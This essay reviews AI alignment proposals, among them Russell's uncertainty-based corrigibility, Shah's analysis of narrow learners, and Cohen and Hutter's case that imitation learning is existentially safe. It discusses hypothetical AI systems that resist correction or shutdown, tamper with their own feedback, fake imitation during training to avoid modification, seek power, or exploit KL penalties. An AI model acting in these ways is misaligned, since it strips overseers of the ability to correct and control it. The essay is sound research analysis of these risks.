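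Petersen also discusses an argument that no system can learn an ultimate goal at all. Learning means correcting something against a standard, so a system that corrects its goal must have a further standard, which is its real goal. Petersen reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer, which is to fix the goal and let the system's beliefs about it change. For example, a machine's goal could be to carry out whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine would have little incentive to harm people while it worked out what those values are, because doing so would probably violate them.

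### Russell's case for uncertainty

Russell proposes something similar, with people's preferences in place of the envelope. The machine should aim to satisfy those preferences, but start out uncertain what they are and use people's behaviour as evidence. The main attraction is that such a machine can have a reason to let people correct it.

Suppose a machine has a plan that is worth either 10 or −10 to a person, and cancelling it is worth 0. The machine can go ahead or let the person decide. The table shows the expected value of each option, depending on how confident the machine is that the plan is good.

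| Confidence that the plan is good | Go ahead | Let a person who never errs decide | Let a person who errs 10% of the time decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

If the person never errs, letting them decide is always at least as good as having the machine go ahead on its own. If they sometimes err, the machine should let them decide only when it is more likely to be wrong than they are. A machine that is 98% confident, for example, should go ahead if the person errs more than 2% of the time.

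Hadfield-Menell describes the same pattern in his work with Russell. A machine that is uncertain about its objective and believes that the person is perfectly rational will always let the person switch it off. A small amount of irrationality removes the guarantee. Under the theory, the machine will lose its incentive to accept people's control as it learns more about what they want.

That would be fine if the machine's confidence were justified. But Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues found that a machine that assumes people care about only a few things becomes overconfident and disobeys them more often than it should. He takes this as an argument for obedience, since designers will probably never manage to list everything people care about.

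Obedience has drawbacks as well. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell recalls Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word. It always went away when users told it to, but it offered help so often that it became a joke. He expects companies to face commercial pressure to make systems that ask less.

Russell's proposal also depends on interpreting behaviour correctly. A machine with a wrong model of the demonstrator can become confident about the wrong preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that observation alone won't correct the model. Even the 10% in the table requires a standard for what counts as a mistake, and that standard depends partly on the person's values.

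### Is a narrow learner safer?

A machine whose only goal is to schedule appointments can still have a reason to resist correction, even though it sounds easier to correct than one with a theory of human flourishing. Shah points out this problem in the simplest design, in which the machine keeps updating its estimate of the reward and always maximises the latest one. Suppose its current estimate assigns a reward of 1 to each appointment, and it makes 50 a week. The person is about to ask it to keep Fridays free, which would reduce the total to 40. By its current estimate, the request would reduce its reward by 10 a week, so it has a reason to disable the part of itself that learns from requests.

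Designers could try to remove this incentive by penalising tampering so heavily that the penalty outweighs anything the machine could gain. Shah considers this promising, but it works only if the machine recognises every form of tampering. Designers could also give the machine a model of the world in which its actions cannot affect the feedback it receives, though this works only if the machine never learns that the model is false.

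A goal that ends tonight gives a machine no reason to resist being corrected tomorrow. But narrow goals can last a long time, and Christiano's own examples, such as acquiring resources, could occupy a machine for decades.

One reply to Shah is that the scope of the goal and the amount of continuing feedback are separate choices. The table shows the four combinations for a machine that manages someone's savings. The machine has learned either that the person wants dollars or that they want a comfortable retirement.

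| Learned goal | Further feedback | If the dollar collapses | If the person decides to give the money away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | No | Keeps collecting dollars | Keeps collecting dollars |
| Dollars | Yes | Collects dollars until someone corrects it | Changes its goal when told |
| Comfortable retirement | No | Moves the savings into something else | Keeps saving for retirement |
| Comfortable retirement | Yes | Moves the savings into something else | Changes its estimate of what the person wants, if it is still uncertain enough |

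A narrow goal without feedback suits a short task in a familiar setting. It is a poor choice over longer periods because the goal goes out of date, and because a machine that optimises a means to an end can behave very badly even if circumstances don't change. Shah argues that a machine with narrow goals needs some source of feedback to act on its own for a very long time.

Christiano and Shah have most hope for combining narrow goals with feedback. The person keeps the long-term goals, so the person and the machine can pursue them together even though the machine has none of its own. The feedback can be simple. If someone asks for an apple, the machine can check whether they mean a fruit or a computer, and report back if the shop has run out and the next village is two hours away. However, somebody has to notice a problem before it does much damage. In the savings example, a person who is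 asleep when the dollar collapses may wake up too late. Shah hopes that better AI tools will help people give feedback on questions that are now too hard for them.

A machine that pursues an ultimate goal without feedback is best able to adapt to changes in the world, but the goal has to be right from the start because any error in it is permanent. The machine also has a strong reason to resist interference, since an interruption could prevent everything it expects to achieve afterwards.

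Russell's proposal combines an ultimate goal with feedback, and it can handle both changes in the table as long as the machine remains uncertain. A much more capable machine might treat people's requests the way parents treat a child's demand for chocolate, as evidence of what the child wants but not as an order. Parents are usually right to do this, but if the machine is wrong about what people want, nobody may be able to overrule it.

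Knowing the purpose of a goal helps a machine when the world changes. Feedback helps when people change or the machine has misunderstood them, so learning only narrow goals does little for safety unless people can still correct the machine.

### Is imitation safe?

Training a machine to imitate people might avoid the choice between narrow and ultimate goals. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced machine trained this way would be very unlikely to take control of humanity and cause its extinction. No human has ever controlled all of humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should copy people well, and a machine that did both of these things would be copying them extremely poorly.

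Critics reply that nobody has ever had the ability to take over the world, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. One critic agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because they won't be powerful enough to be dangerous. Defenders answer that most people who already had 10 million dollars wouldn't take large risks to get 10 trillion. The critic would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted that much. There is little evidence either way. The claim about extinction is more secure, because extinction would kill a person's own family and friends.

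Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitation is dangerous. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, is about a predictor that seeks power in order to predict better. They reconstruct it in five steps:

1. To imitate a person, a machine has to predict what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.
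4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity and all available resources.
5. The part of the machine that makes these decisions will recognise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the claim about most goals is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas accurate prediction is quite a short-term one. This is a good reply if the goal is to get the current prediction right, since a prediction due in one second can't benefit from a data centre that takes a year to build. But a component that aimed for accuracy over all future predictions would make the same decisions in training, provided it never had a chance to sacrifice one prediction to improve later ones. We therefore can't tell from accurate predictions which of the two goals the component has, just as we can't tell from the recording of the locked room why the person left.

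Cohen and Hutter rely more on another reply, that the component wouldn't learn that it could affect the world. It could model its decisions as affecting only the calculation that produces the prediction, or as affecting a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit its experience, because engineers build computers so that an unfinished calculation has no effect outside the computer. The second model is more complicated because it has to specify how every possible decision would change the world, including decisions the component never makes. Detailed knowledge of Earth doesn't supply this information.

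Whether training favours the simpler model is an empirical question. The reply also applies better to isolated predictions than to a system that works for hours and observes the results of its actions.

Another of the six arguments, from David Krueger, is that a machine trained to copy people might adopt their goals instead. "Achieve X" can be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so the machine might learn to achieve X by the most effective means, including taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a machine clever enough to do that could tell human plans from optimal ones, and that people never take over the world to make sure they finish a task. Human demonstrations should easily rule out such an extreme rule, but they are weaker evidence against a machine that is only somewhat more single-minded than a person.

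Cohen and Hutter also consider a component that imitates people during training to protect itself from modification, then pursues its own goal. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. They argue that this takes no intelligence, so training should gradually replace the component with something simpler. They don't regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on how the network works.

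Even if all these replies succeed, they concern only extinction, and an imitator could cause serious harm short of that. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can't write a workable plan for taking over the world. But a character in a story can blackmail an executive without superhuman planning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, expresses more concern about imitation. It argues that training a model to imitate what people write plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

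### What developers add to imitation

Imitation alone may also be too limited to produce a powerful system. Critics doubt that an imitator could reproduce the way people master a new subject over months. In their thought experiment, a model studies every stage of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster, at a chess rating of 2500. They think the model could not go on to reach 3500 without further training. Others reply that a language model could write out a search through possible moves and learn from the results. Adding another way of learning may make the system more capable, but the argument that imitation is safe would no longer cover all of it. For instance, a Pac-Man program that learned from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if further training rewarded only its score.

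Developers already add reinforcement learning to imitation, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator's behaviour. Cohen, Hutter, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent. A good imitator gives some probability to strange actions in unfamiliar situations, because it doesn't know what a person would do there. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, however harmful the action is. The agent therefore has a reason to take it whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly as the theory describes, but their experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice.

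A proposed theoretical alternative builds on the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). That imitator asks the demonstrator what to do when it is uncertain, and its questions soon become rare. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, a theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. This approach brings back continuing feedback without anyone having to specify the demonstrator's goals.

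Bengio and colleagues suggest separating knowledge of people's goals from the pursuit of any goal. Their proposed system would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would mark most text as something somebody claimed, so when a person writes "I want to survive", the system would treat this as a fact to explain, without adopting survival as a goal. Because training would never reward a prediction for what happens after its release, it wouldn't favour a predictor for influencing later events. This addresses the worry about long-term accuracy more directly than Cohen and Hutter's reply does.

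The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, one of which is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. The paper specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but does not give a complete method for it. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

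A separate safeguard would use the predictor to estimate the probability of particular harms before the system releases an answer or takes an action. The predictor could make these estimates without learning anyone's ultimate goals, but people would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept.
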